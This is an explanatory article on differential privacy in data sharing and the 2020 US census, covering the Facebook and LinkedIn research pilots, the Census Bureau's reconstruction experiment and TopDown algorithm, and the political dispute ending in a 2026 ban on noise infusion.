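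LinkedIn and Dailymotion chose different safeguards. LinkedIn's data had about 70 million rows, each recording the top post in a user's feed during one session. OpenDP, which makes open-source software for differential privacy, reports that LinkedIn required noise in every query and set a privacy budget for each. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) reports that Dailymotion supplied 10 million records and had its staff review each query by hand. *OpenMined*, a case study on the British government's website, states that queries on both platforms were differentially private. Wagh and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenMined, give more detail, but they also describe one Dailymotion statistic as differentially private.

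The researchers used the Gini coefficient to compare how evenly each algorithm spread its recommendations. The coefficient is 0 if every item gets an equal share and 1 if a single item gets all of them.

| Algorithm | Gini coefficient | Share of recommendations going to the top 10% of items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LinkedIn, AI ranking | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 25% |
| LinkedIn, traditional ranking | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 23% |
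| Dailymotion, main algorithm | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 75% |
| Dailymotion, second algorithm | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 48% |

The gap between the two companies is far too large to come from the noise, but the two LinkedIn figures are too close to tell apart with confidence. At Dailymotion, the researchers also examined videos with sexual or violent content. The main algorithm, which handled 77% of traffic, recommended videos of every kind, while two others recommended only the milder ones. Beers and Toner report that the algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

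Wagh and colleagues also report that technology, finance and law accounted for two to three times as large a share of LinkedIn posts as of US jobs. They present this as an example of uncovering algorithmic bias, but it may simply reflect who uses LinkedIn.

All of these questions concern very large groups, for which noise barely affects the results, so the pilot tested differential privacy under the conditions where it works best. LinkedIn's mock data were also cleaner than the real data and had few extreme values, so code that worked on the mock data had problems on the real data. The researchers had to send further requests to find out why. If a project has a fixed total privacy budget, each of these requests uses some of it.

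Beers and Toner point out that the companies could refuse any question. They suggest that legislation should require companies to accept important research they would rather decline. The researchers also had to rely on each company to load complete and accurate data, and an earlier project with Facebook had gone wrong because the data did not meet that standard.

### Facebook and Social Science One

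Social Science One, led by the political scientist Gary King and the law professor Nathaniel Persily, arranged for academics to study how people shared links on Facebook and to publish without the company's approval. King and Persily expected the data in about two months, but it took twenty. While researchers waited, a statement published by the Social Science Research Council said Facebook had still not provided "anything approaching adequate data access".

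The main obstacle was legal. Facebook argued that European privacy rules and its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission sometimes ruled out sharing data on individuals, even with the names removed. King and Persily disagreed and thought it would be enough to group the data by link, vet the researchers and monitor their analyses. But they acknowledged that Facebook had paid a $5 billion fine after the Cambridge Analytica scandal and would bear the consequences if King and Persily were wrong about the law. They accepted differential privacy, which the US Census Bureau was also adopting, as "a technological solution to a political problem".

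Facebook's Condor URLs dataset came out in early 2020, with more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million links. It counted views, clicks, shares and reactions by month, country, age and gender. Messing's team at Facebook built the dataset, and *Facebook Condor URLs Data Release* (Messing, 2020) describes its protection as "action-level", meaning that it hides whether a particular user took a particular action on a particular link. Someone who took thousands of actions gets weaker protection for their behaviour as a whole.

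For most kinds of action, the noise had a standard deviation of 10, so a row with 5 comments could easily appear as −8 or 17. Averaging over 10,000 rows reduced the standard deviation to 0.1, so researchers could still study broad patterns. Some researchers with access objected that this missed the point of the project, because a disinformation campaign may involve only a few links. King and Persily conceded that the protections might make some valid questions about small groups impossible to answer. For most other purposes, they compared the loss to having a large sample instead of the full data.

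Noise can also bias results, which is easier to overlook than added uncertainty. Evans and King (2022), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, warn that it can shrink or exaggerate an estimated effect, or even reverse its sign. Take a simple regression that uses clicks to predict shares. If the true click counts have a variance of 100 and the noise adds another 100, the estimated effect of clicks comes out at half its true size:

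estimated effect = true effect × 100 / (100 + 100)

Because Facebook published how much noise it added, researchers can correct for it. Evans and King developed corrections for linear regression and descriptive statistics, though the corrected estimates have larger margins of error. A later study, *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold*, used the known noise to calculate confidence intervals for monthly shares and comments in 46 countries.

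In September 2021, researchers learned of a much worse problem with the US data they had been using for about two years. The data covered only about half of Facebook's US users, those who had engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021). Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed the discrepancy when he compared the dataset with a report on popular posts that Facebook had published that August, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*. Facebook blamed a technical error.

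In *Addendum to: Research note: Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated an earlier analysis on the corrected data. The correction lowered the estimated share of clicks that went to fake news in December 2018 from 10% to 7%. That was still nearly three times the 2.5% they found in a representative sample of Facebook use. They attribute the gap to the dataset's rule of including a link only after about 100 public shares, since people share fake news publicly more often than other links they see.

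For this statistic, the missing users and the 100-share rule distorted the result far more than noise would have over so many rows. Correcting for the noise could not have fixed either problem, and a commitment to the incomplete data would not have revealed the missing users. Giglietto found the error because he had a second source to compare the data with.

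## How noise was added to the 2020 US census

The US Census Bureau faces a harder version of Facebook's problem because the law requires it to publish detailed counts but forbids it to reveal anyone's answers. The counts determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. They also guide at least $675 billion of federal spending a year, according to *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022). States use the counts to draw voting districts of roughly equal population, which requires figures for every census block, the smallest area in the census. The average inhabited block has about 49 residents.

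Title 13 of the US Code makes it a crime to publish anything that would let a reader identify a particular person's answers.

### Record swapping

From 1990 to 2010, the Bureau relied mainly on record swapping. Before producing its tables, it swapped some households' records with those of households elsewhere, concentrating on households that stood out where they lived. Someone who saw a single Asian family in a block's table therefore couldn't be sure that the family lived there. The Bureau kept the details secret because they would have helped an attacker, so researchers could not work out how much error the swaps added.

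Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) report in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* that 96.4% of the records in the swapped 2010 file still matched the originals on block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity. The figure was 74% in blocks with fewer than ten residents.

The Bureau treated even the swapped file as confidential. It released individual records only as a 10% sample, and only for areas with at least 100,000 people. But it published more than 150 billion statistics from the same file, many of them for single blocks, because it assumed that totals reveal less than records.

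### Turning totals back into records

Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, a protest against a June 2026 order restricting noise in federal statistics, gives an example of how that assumption fails. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. To avoid exposing any company's staff numbers, the statistics office publishes only totals for pairs of companies. Let *a* and *b* be the staff of North Bend's brewery and bottler, and *c* and *d* the staff of South Bend's. With invented figures, the totals might be:

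- Beer businesses in North Bend: *a* + *b* = 17
- Beer businesses in South Bend: *c* + *d* = 28
- Breweries in the county: *a* + *c* = 32
- Bottlers in the county: *b* + *d* = 13
- Publicly owned beer businesses: *a* + *d* = 20

If every company has at least one employee, the first four totals leave 12 possible answers, and the fifth narrows them to one. Adding the third and fifth totals and subtracting the second gives 2*a* = 24, so North Bend's brewery employs 12 people, and the other three numbers follow. If the office had added random noise to each total, the same calculation would give only a rough estimate.

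The Bureau tried this on its own 2010 tables, using 34 of the 180 published sets. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident, and three tables were enough to show that he was white, not Hispanic and aged 25 to 29. For larger blocks, software searched for a list of residents that fitted every table, then checked whether any other list also fitted. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one list was possible. Anyone could confirm this without seeing confidential data, although the list would match the swapped records, which could differ from the original answers.

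Nationwide, 91.9% of the reconstructed records matched an original record when Abowd, Adams and colleagues compared ages in groups, and 46.6% matched when they compared exact ages.

### What guessing would have achieved

The reconstructed records contained no names, so the team matched them by block, sex and age to lists of names and addresses from four commercial data companies. For 68 million people, or 24% of those on the lists, the race and ethnicity in the matched record agreed with the person's real census answers. To imitate a better-informed attacker, the team replaced the commercial data with accurate census data on block, sex and age. That raised the number to 208.5 million, about three-quarters of the people it could test.

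In an earlier version of the experiment, the worst case had been about 180 million people. John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, called those results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming", according to *Shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021).

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had not compared its success with chance. They likened this to a clinical trial without a control group, and their simulation suggested that chance would produce most of the matches. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* added that anyone can guess a resident's race fairly well by naming the block's majority group, and that census tables are meant to allow this kind of inference.

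Abowd, Adams and colleagues later made the comparison themselves. The table shows the share of attempted identifications in which the inferred race and ethnicity were correct. The last column covers people whose race and ethnicity differed from those of the largest group in their block, who were the only person there of their sex and age group, and whose block had only one possible reconstruction.

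| Method | Everyone, commercial data | Everyone, accurate data | People unlike their neighbours, accurate data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| Guessing the block's largest group | 45.9% | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Guessing in proportion to the block's groups | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.2% |

The critics were right that, over the whole population, an attacker with commercial data would have done better by guessing. But guessing fails for people who differ from their neighbours, and these are the people swapping was supposed to protect. The reconstruction was almost always right about them, which was possible only because the Bureau had used their own answers in its tables.

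This group contains 3.4 million people. The attack with accurate data found a possible match for 2.4 million of them and was right about 2.3 million. With commercial data, it was right about 560,000. The paper's abstract gives the size of the whole group, 3.4 million, as the number of correct inferences.

*A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (Muralidhar, 2022) argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the same tables, so no match could be trusted. The check for other possible lists found none for 70% of blocks, so this objection does not apply to them. Ruggles also argued that an investigator would give up after finding that most of the reconstructed data were wrong. Most of the data were wrong about exact ages, but an investigator could search only the blocks with a single solution.

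In the experiment, Abowd, Adams and colleagues inferred only race and ethnicity, which many people don't hide. They suggest that a larger attack could reveal a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or more occupants than a lease allows. This is plausible because the tables also described households, but the researchers did not try it.

### Noisy counts from nation to block

For 2020, the Bureau replaced swapping with TopDown, an algorithm built on differential privacy. For the redistricting file, the first detailed release, TopDown sorted residents into 2,016 categories. Each category combined one of eight types of housing, one of two age groups (under 18 and adult), Hispanic or non-Hispanic origin, and one of 63 combinations of races.

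TopDown first added noise to counts at six levels: the nation, states, counties, tracts (areas of about 4,000 people), block groups and blocks. It did this for the 2,016 categories and also for broader counts, such as total population. Each count received a random whole number *x*, positive or negative, with a probability proportional to

e<sup>−*x*²/2*σ*²</sup>

This is a bell curve centred on zero, and *σ* is very nearly its standard deviation. The Bureau kept its accounts in a unit called *ρ* (rho), which suits this kind of noise, and converted the total to *ε* for the public. The noise in a particular count depended on its share of the budget:

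*σ* = 1 / √(*ρ* × level's share × count's share within the level)

In the final settings, *ρ* was 2.56 for data on people. Counties received 10.9% of that, and 76.3% of the counties' share went to total population, so *σ* for that count was about 2.2 people.

The next stage turned the noisy counts into a usable census. TopDown started with the nation, finding the non-negative numbers closest to the noisy counts and rounding them to whole numbers. It then kept the national counts fixed and repeated the process for the states, requiring the state counts to add up to the national ones, and continued this way down to the blocks. Finally, it wrote an artificial record for every person counted, because the Bureau's existing software made tables from individual records and could not handle negative or fractional counts.

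Adding noise only to the blocks would have been simpler but far less accurate for larger areas. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues consider a budget that would give each of 5.9 million blocks noise with a standard deviation of 1. Adding up the blocks would give the national total noise with a standard deviation of about 2,400. If TopDown splits the same budget equally among the six levels, the standard deviation is about 2.4 at every level, including the nation.

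### The counts left exact

TopDown added no noise to three kinds of count:

- the total population of each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico
- the number of housing units in each block
- the number and type of occupied group quarters in each block, such as prisons, nursing homes and student housing

State totals stayed exact because the Constitution requires an "actual Enumeration" for dividing House seats among the states. The other two exact counts were already semi-public, since the Bureau shares address counts with local governments so they can correct its address list. The Bureau still added noise to the number of people living in a block's homes or prison. Block populations had been exact in 2010, and the Census Bureau's *Protecting the Confidentiality of the 2020 Census Redistricting Data* (2021) describes this as essentially the key to reconstruction.

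### Bias from the adjustment

The noise was as likely to raise a count as to lower it, but the adjustment biased the counts. Suppose four blocks are empty and a fifth has 100 residents. If the noise is 4, −4, 2, −2 and 0, the noisy counts are 4, −4, 2, −2 and 100, which still add up to 100. The closest non-negative numbers with that total are 2, 0, 0, 0 and 98. An empty block has gained two people, and the fifth has lost two even though its own noise was zero.

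This happened on a large scale because most categories in most blocks are empty. Under the final settings, *σ* for each of a block's 2,016 categories was about 3.2, so more than 800 of them would typically come out negative before the adjustment. When Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues applied these settings to 2010 data, blocks that should have been empty gained 2.7 people on average. Blocks with 1,000 or more residents typically lost about 26.

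The bias also varied with racial diversity. The most diverse fifth of block groups lost an average of 2.9 people each, while the least diverse fifth gained 1.7. A diverse area has residents in more categories, and each of those categories can lose people to offset false residents elsewhere.

Another test supports the view that the adjustment caused the losses. The team kept the privacy budget the same but changed the adjustment so that it set total populations before the detailed categories. The average loss in the most diverse fifth of tracts fell from 0.26 people to 0.04. For block groups, it fell only from 3.1 to 2.9.

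The noise made an adjustment necessary, but the Bureau could reduce the bias without weakening privacy, either by improving the adjustment or by publishing the noisy counts with the negative numbers left in.

### How the budget grew

Between 2019 and 2021, the Bureau released demonstration files made by running successive versions of the system on 2010 census data, so that users could compare the results with the published 2010 census.

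| File | *ε* for people | *ε* for housing units | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2019 and May 2020 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| September and November 2020 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| April 2021, lower setting | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| April 2021, higher setting | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Final redistricting file, August 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |

In its April announcement, the Census Bureau (2021) gave *ε* as 4.5 for all the earlier files. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues give 6 for the first two, which is probably right because they list the settings file by file. Those two files also used a different kind of noise, so their *ε* isn't strictly comparable with the later figures.

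The Census Bureau deliberately set the early budgets low and always expected to use a higher one for the real census, according to its *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021). But users judged the system by the files they had. The California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy* records "significant distortions" in small areas and in data on race.

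For the April files, the Bureau did more than 600 trial runs to find the smallest budget that would meet its accuracy target. The target required that, in areas with at least 500 people, the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population be within 5 percentage points of the true figure at least 95% of the time. The Bureau raised the budget to 19.61 after users asked for better figures on towns, tribal areas, race and vacant homes, according to its June announcement (Census Bureau, 2021).

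That announcement called the new budget "exponentially higher" than 12.2. This is correct for the formal limit, e<sup>*ε*</sup>, which became about 1,650 times looser, but *ρ* rose only 2.4-fold. Because noise is inversely proportional to the square root of *ρ*, a count that kept the same share of the budget would have had about 35% less noise.

Blocks' share of the privacy budget for data about people fell from 51% to 4%, so their allocation dropped from *ρ* = 0.53 to *ρ* = 0.10. The noise in the block counts more than doubled even though the total budget rose, but better figures for the block groups that contain the blocks may have offset some of the increase.

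### How large the errors were

Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues measured these average errors by running the final settings on the unswapped 2010 records. The last column adds up the errors in all 63 race categories.

| Area | Error in total population | Errors across all race categories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State | 0 | 393 |
| County | 1.75 | 126 |
| Tract | 1.9 | 35 |
| Block group | 16.0 | 41 |
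| Block | 4.9 | 8 |

Block groups did worse than tracts because TopDown used its own groups of blocks, drawn to follow the boundaries of towns and tribal areas. The official block groups often had to be pieced together from parts of TopDown's groups.

For counties, the error from noise is far smaller than the census's ordinary errors. In one simulation, repeating the 2010 census changed a county's count by 117 people on average. In another, which also covered people the census missed or counted twice, the average error was 964 people. For blocks, the corresponding figures were 1.5 and 5.4 people, and the average error from noise was about three times the first and slightly below the second.

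An error of five people matters little in a block of 500, but in blocks with one to nine residents the average error was 3.3 people, so the published figure for a single such block is close to useless. Small groups in larger areas have the same problem. Misplacing 35 people in a tract hardly affects the counts of its main racial groups, but it could badly distort the count of a group with only ten members there. The Bureau's accuracy target did not protect against this because it covered only the largest group in each area.

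### What an epsilon of 19.61 guarantees

Taken at face value, the formal guarantee is extremely weak. At *ε* = 19.61, changing one person's record could make a particular set of published results up to 330 million times as likely. The Bureau's version also allows a chance of at most about one in ten billion that this limit fails. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) concludes that the actual protection at such high values is "harder to know".

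The total overstates the risk for some individual facts, because it covers everything in the file. Suppose an attacker wants to know which of two blocks in the same TopDown group a person lives in. Only the block-level counts help, and their share of the budget corresponds to an *ε* of about 3.2, or a factor of 24. That limit is still loose, but meaningful. The Bureau could also publish its code and settings without weakening the guarantee, which was impossible with swapping.

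The guarantee does not cover the exact counts. *Census TopDown* (2022) describes the system's overall privacy guarantees as "poorly understood". The figure of 19.61 applies only to the redistricting file, and each later release from the same records adds to the privacy loss.

The best evidence that the noise protected people is experimental. Abowd, Adams and colleagues applied TopDown to the 2010 data, using the settings for a later, more detailed 2020 file, and repeated their attack. Among people unlike their neighbours, the attack was right in 22% of attempts, down from 95%. That is about as accurate as guessing in proportion to each group's share of the block. The attack also found possible matches for far fewer of these people. A more sophisticated attack might do better.

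They also tested older methods. When half of all households were swapped, the attack was still right 78% of the time for the same group, and most statistics were far less accurate than with TopDown. Blanking out revealing figures under the 1980 rules would have removed up to 88% of the block-level redistricting tables. The comparison is somewhat unfair to swapping, because the version tested did not concentrate on the smallest blocks. A better-targeted version might have protected more people for the same loss of accuracy.

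## The dispute over census accuracy, from 2019 to the 2026 ban on noise

The dispute began in October 2019, when the Bureau released its first noisy test file, and was still going seven years later. Data users made three complaints, often in the same letter. Some said the figures were too inaccurate for their work, and some said they couldn't tell how inaccurate the figures were. Others objected to who had made the decision, at first the Bureau's own statisticians and later the political appointees above them. A larger privacy-loss budget could ease the first complaint but did little for the other two.

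### Why statisticians and privacy researchers accepted the noise

The Bureau's statisticians wanted to keep publishing detailed tables for small areas without breaking Title 13. Their reconstruction of the 2010 records persuaded them that they could no longer do this with swapping. Abowd and the economist Ian Schmutte argued in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2019) that how much accuracy to give up for privacy is a choice society has to make, not a purely technical matter.

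Privacy researchers outside the government mostly supported the change, but some wanted the Bureau to disclose more about its process. In August 2021, Dwork, King of Social Science One and Ruth Greenwood, an election-law specialist at Harvard, asked the Bureau to publish the noisy counts from before TopDown adjusted them. The Bureau published them for the redistricting data in 2023, after a political scientist sued for them under freedom-of-information law.

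### Demographers and small populations

Demographers use census counts to calculate rates for small places and groups. If two of a county's 40 residents over 85 die in a year, the death rate is 50 per thousand. If noise changes the published population to 32, the same two deaths give a rate of 63. In *How differential privacy will affect our understanding of health disparities in the United States*, Santos-Lozada, Howard and Verdery (2020) tested this with the first demonstration file. They found large changes in the counts of minorities in small and rural areas, and therefore in their death rates.

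Ruggles also objected to the legal reasoning. In *Differential Privacy and Census Data* (2019), he and his colleagues argued that the law forbids the Bureau from revealing who a respondent is, and that differential privacy goes much further by hiding characteristics even when nobody can tell whose they are. The Bureau later answered part of his criticism of the reconstruction experiment by comparing the results with guessing, but this didn't settle how much protection the law requires.

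Other researchers kept objecting after the redistricting data came out. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Census Bureau Head Fends Off Critics of 'Differential Privacy' Tool* reports that the Bureau's director, Robert Santos, defended the method against a letter from prominent researchers who thought it made the data less useful. Demographers won one concession in December 2022, when the Bureau said that the science did not yet exist to apply differential privacy to the American Community Survey, its large yearly survey of income, housing and other subjects. The survey kept its older protections, including swapping.

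### Two answers from redistricting analysts

Mapmakers who draw voting districts had the most specific legal worry. The Supreme Court requires a state's congressional districts to have almost exactly equal populations, and mapmakers often get them to within one person by census counts. State legislative districts have more leeway. Analysts also use census data to show that racial groups vote differently, which is central to many lawsuits under the Voting Rights Act.

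Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) tested the Bureau's April 2021 files in *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting*. They found that the system tended to undercount racially or politically mixed precincts, and that districts drawn from the noisy data would probably violate the equal-population rule "as currently interpreted". They could also still predict people's race accurately from public information, so they doubted that the noise added much privacy protection. But census tables are meant to allow such predictions, which weakens that last argument.

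Cohen, Duchin and colleagues reached more reassuring conclusions in *Census TopDown*. Using reconstructed data for Texas, they found that mapmakers could still balance districts tolerably well and that analysts could still detect racially polarised voting. Noise distorts the voting analysis mainly through very small precincts, and analysts can reduce the distortion by giving those precincts less weight.

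The two studies differ partly over what equality means. A congressional district has about 760,000 residents, and the census misses or double-counts far more of them than TopDown moves across a boundary, so equality to within one person never described where people actually live. But courts compare the published figures, and those had been good enough for that purpose. Kenny and colleagues asked whether noise would upset this legal standard, while Cohen and colleagues asked whether a careful analyst could still analyze districts with the noisy data.

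The dispute was partly settled after the Bureau raised the privacy budget in June 2021 and later released the noisy counts, which gave its critics better data. In *Evaluating bias and noise induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's privacy protection methods* (2024), Kenny and colleagues used these counts and two separate runs of TopDown on 2010 data. They found that TopDown's final figures were about as accurate as those produced by swapping. For both methods, the errors were generally no larger than other census errors, though they could be substantial in places with few people. The raw noisy counts were too noisy to use without statistical correction, particularly for Hispanic and multiracial people.

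This is the best evidence in the dispute because it comes from people who had published the opposite concern. It also shows that the adjustment, which had caused much of the bias, removed a lot of noise.

### Civil-rights groups, tribes and local governments

Civil-rights groups had reasons to want both accuracy and privacy. They needed accurate counts by race to argue for districts in which minority voters could elect their preferred candidates. They also had to assure frightened families that their answers would stay confidential, after fighting the first Trump administration's attempt to add a citizenship question. In a 2021 report, the Mexican American Legal Defense and Educational Fund and Asian Americans Advancing Justice | AAJC warned that the noise in the test files could harm Latino and Asian American communities in redistricting.

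Tribal governments use the counts to plan services and claim funding, often for reservations with only a few hundred people, and towns have similar needs. The Bureau responded by fitting TopDown's block groups to tribal and town boundaries and by raising the privacy-loss budget. These changes made population totals more accurate, but the Bureau could not do the same for counts of small groups within small places without exposing the people who most needed protection.

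### Alabama's lawsuit

Alabama sued in March 2021 to keep differential privacy out of the redistricting data, and 16 other states supported the suit, according to Georgetown CCF's *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). Federal law requires the Census Bureau to send the states population counts for drawing districts, and Alabama argued that deliberately altered numbers did not meet that requirement.

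Both sides relied on technical experts. The state's *Notice of Evidentiary Submission with Exhibits* (2021) lists a report that its expert, Michael Barber, wrote in reply to a brief from data-privacy experts. The exhibits also include a draft memo about "Concerns with Intentionally Distorting the Population Tabulations".

A district court refused in June to block the method, and Alabama later dropped the case, so the lawsuit produced no ruling on whether noise is compatible with the equal-population rule. The Bureau published the noisy data in August, and states across the country used them to draw their districts.

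### Counts that were never exact

In *Differential Perspectives* (2022), danah boyd and Jayshree Sarathy argue that better explanations alone would not have ended the dispute, because the sides disagreed about what a census count is. The Bureau's technical staff regarded every published count as already an estimate, because some households never reply, the Bureau fills the gaps with statistical estimates, and it had been swapping records for decades. They saw noise of a known size as an improvement on swapping, the extent of which was secret. Many users had treated the counts as facts, so they thought the Bureau was making correct numbers wrong.

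boyd and Sarathy call this shared belief in precise counts a "statistical imaginary", and they think the Bureau will have to build a new one if it wants to regain trust. The test files made matters worse in one respect. Users measured the noise by comparing each file with the published 2010 tables, which contained swaps they couldn't see. The old figures therefore looked like the truth, and every difference looked like damage from the new method.

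Their account fits the redistricting dispute and Alabama's lawsuit well, but it fits Ruggles' objection less well. Demographers know that censuses contain errors, and he objected that the Bureau was adding more to prevent a harm he thought it had exaggerated.

In *Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy*, Steed, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied federal grants to school districts, which depend on estimates of how many poor children live in each district. In their simulation, existing errors in the estimates misdirected about $1 billion a year, and adding noise at the strict setting of *ε* = 0.1 misdirected roughly another $50 million. The existing errors particularly harmed marginalised groups. Changes to the funding rules could reduce the harm from both the existing errors and the added noise.

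The study simulated a simple form of noise rather than TopDown, so it can't show how much money any particular district lost under the 2020 system. But it does show that the alarm was selective, because people had argued for years about the smaller error and had rarely protested the larger one, which had long affected how money was distributed.

### From a technical dispute to a political campaign

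After 2023, the loudest objections came from Republican politicians. In August 2025, Representative August Pfluger introduced the COUNT Act, which would add a citizenship question to the census and end the use of differential privacy. In October, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana asked the Commerce Secretary to republish the 2020 census from the raw data. His letter, printed in *Senator Banks Calls for Investigation into 2020 Census Miscounts and Data Integrity* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2025), claims that differential privacy "scrambles the populations of states and voting districts" and links this to miscounts in 14 states and six extra congressional seats for Democrats.

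The claim about states is wrong, because TopDown did not change their total populations. The errors that Banks lists, such as an undercount of 5.04% in Arkansas, are coverage errors, which occur when the census misses people or counts them twice. Banks is right that the noise changed the published populations of small areas. Banks is also right that only a few officials can see the original figures, a restriction that comes from Title 13.

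According to Talking Points Memo's *How a Baseless, Right-Wing Social Media Panic Led to Dramatic Changes* (2026), Banks' post on the subject got more than 8.5 million views. Ruggles, a critic of differential privacy, told the site that ending it "will have no impact on anything political". Ruggles said the adjustments were much too small to affect how many seats a state gets.

In September 2025, America First Legal, a group co-founded by the White House adviser Stephen Miller, made a similar claim in a lawsuit to force the release of new 2020 results. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, an NPR story, reports that a three-judge court ruled that the challenge came too late, and that the refiled case was about a different technique, imputation, which the Bureau uses to estimate how many people live at addresses it could not reach. The court entered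 judgment in July 2026, and the plaintiffs appealed to the Supreme Court. In its *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, the Department of Justice asks the justices to uphold the judgment, so the Trump administration was defending the 2020 census in court while its Commerce Department was banning one of the methods used to produce it.

The Census Project's *House Committee Seeks Extensive Census Details* (2026) reports that James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked the Census Bureau in March for its documents on errors in the 2020 count, including any caused by differential privacy.

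### What the June 2026 order says

The Commerce Department issued Department Administrative Order 216-26 on June 4, 2026. It applies to statistics published by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces the figures for national income. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) ranks three kinds of protection:

- **Coarsening** is the preferred method. It means publishing less detail, for example by rounding numbers, combining groups or giving ranges.
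- **Suppression**, which means withholding figures, is a last resort. The agencies may use it only where the law prohibits coarsening or where coarsening would largely defeat the accuracy or usefulness of a product.
- **Noise infusion** "shall not be used for any statistical product".

The order defines noise infusion as changing a dataset by adding random values to some entries. It doesn't name any technique, so the Bureau had to decide what the ban covers. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026), in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, report the interpretation that the Bureau's leaders gave at a statisticians' conference in August. Under that interpretation, the ban covers differential privacy, which caused the dispute; record swapping, which the Bureau used in 1990, 2000 and 2010; and, in most cases, synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate real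 ones.

The ban still allows some randomness. In probabilistic rounding, for instance, a count of 7 might have a 60% chance of becoming 5 and a 40% chance of becoming 10, which averages 7. The Bureau's leaders permit this because it leaves the underlying records intact. But it is hard to see a principle that separates this method from TopDown, which also left the confidential records intact and added its noise to counts made from them.

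The order does not override the law, and acting director George Cook said the Bureau's reading of Title 13 had not changed. The Bureau still cannot legally publish tables from which someone could reconstruct and identify individual records. If exact tables carry that risk and noise is forbidden, the Bureau has to publish fewer or coarser tables.

### The case for the ban

The order makes "accurate and objective information" the department's primary objective. A spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's statistics, but did not reply when NPR asked for examples. At the conference, the Bureau's leaders said that noise is difficult to explain to data users and that the White House budget office had repeatedly raised concerns about it. Jarosz and colleagues report that the leaders supported these reasons with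 anecdotes but no research.

A reader who commented on Dwork's protest against the order made the practical case for it better than the department did. The reader looked up Kiryas Joel, a Hasidic Jewish village in New York, and found that the 2020 census reported 17 Native American residents there. A user can't tell from the table whether those residents are real, come from mistakes on the forms, or were produced by TopDown. Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who hosted the article, agreed that absurd-looking results are a drawback and that supporters of differential privacy should explain it better.

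Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that supporters consider the older methods more transparent. They are in one respect, because a reader who sees "10 to 19 residents" knows that the true figure lies in that range, and a reader who sees a blank cell knows that a figure is missing. The order's objection to secrecy is therefore reasonable, but it applies more strongly to record swapping than to TopDown, whose code and settings were public.

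Some supporters of the ban want something else. In an explainer quoted by Dwork, the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by White House budget director Russell Vought, complains that differential privacy would make it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" even if the census asked about citizenship. Taken literally, this is an objection to keeping people's answers confidential, which Title 13 requires with or without noise.

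### Would the figures be more accurate?

The order can make an individual published number more accurate, but does not guarantee it. Rounding a population to the nearest ten changes it by 2.5 people on average, which is more than TopDown's average error of 1.75 for counties but less than its 4.9 for blocks. Rounding would also make a block with three residents appear empty.

The comparison also leaves out privacy protection. Rounding would make a calculation like the one in Dwork's brewery example harder, but each rounded total still puts firm limits on the true values, and a large set of tables contains many such limits. To prevent reconstruction, the Bureau might have to round much more heavily or drop many of the tables. Desfontaines argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that taking away a tool does not remove the trade-off between privacy and useful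 data.

The loss would be greatest in small places. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) notes that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants. Schools there plan with counts of children by single year of age, which the Bureau might replace with counts by five- or ten-year age group. Noise would have made each count slightly wrong, but schools can't tell from a ten-year group how many children will start next autumn.

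Abowd told NPR that coarsening was "guaranteed to reduce the level of detail drastically" in the 2030 redistricting data, and that he was "pretty sure most" mapmakers would find such data unusable. Abowd designed the banned system, so he is not a neutral source, but the Bureau's current leaders gave a similar warning. They said the last redistricting file without noise dated from 1980. That file had less detail on race, no count of people old enough to vote, and block figures for only some areas.

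### Who opposed the ban, and who had the right to decide

Many people who had fought the noise did not welcome its end. APDU reports that even critics of the 2020 method had "deep concerns" about the order. In September, The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, wrote to the Commerce Secretary to protest the delay that the order had caused to the American Community Survey. The signers included IPUMS, the population database that Ruggles created and directs, as well as Asian Americans Advancing Justice | AAJC and the National Congress of American Indians. National associations of counties, home builders and restaurants also signed. The signers asked the department to resolve the delay but did not demand that it withdraw the order, so not every signer necessarily wants the noise back.

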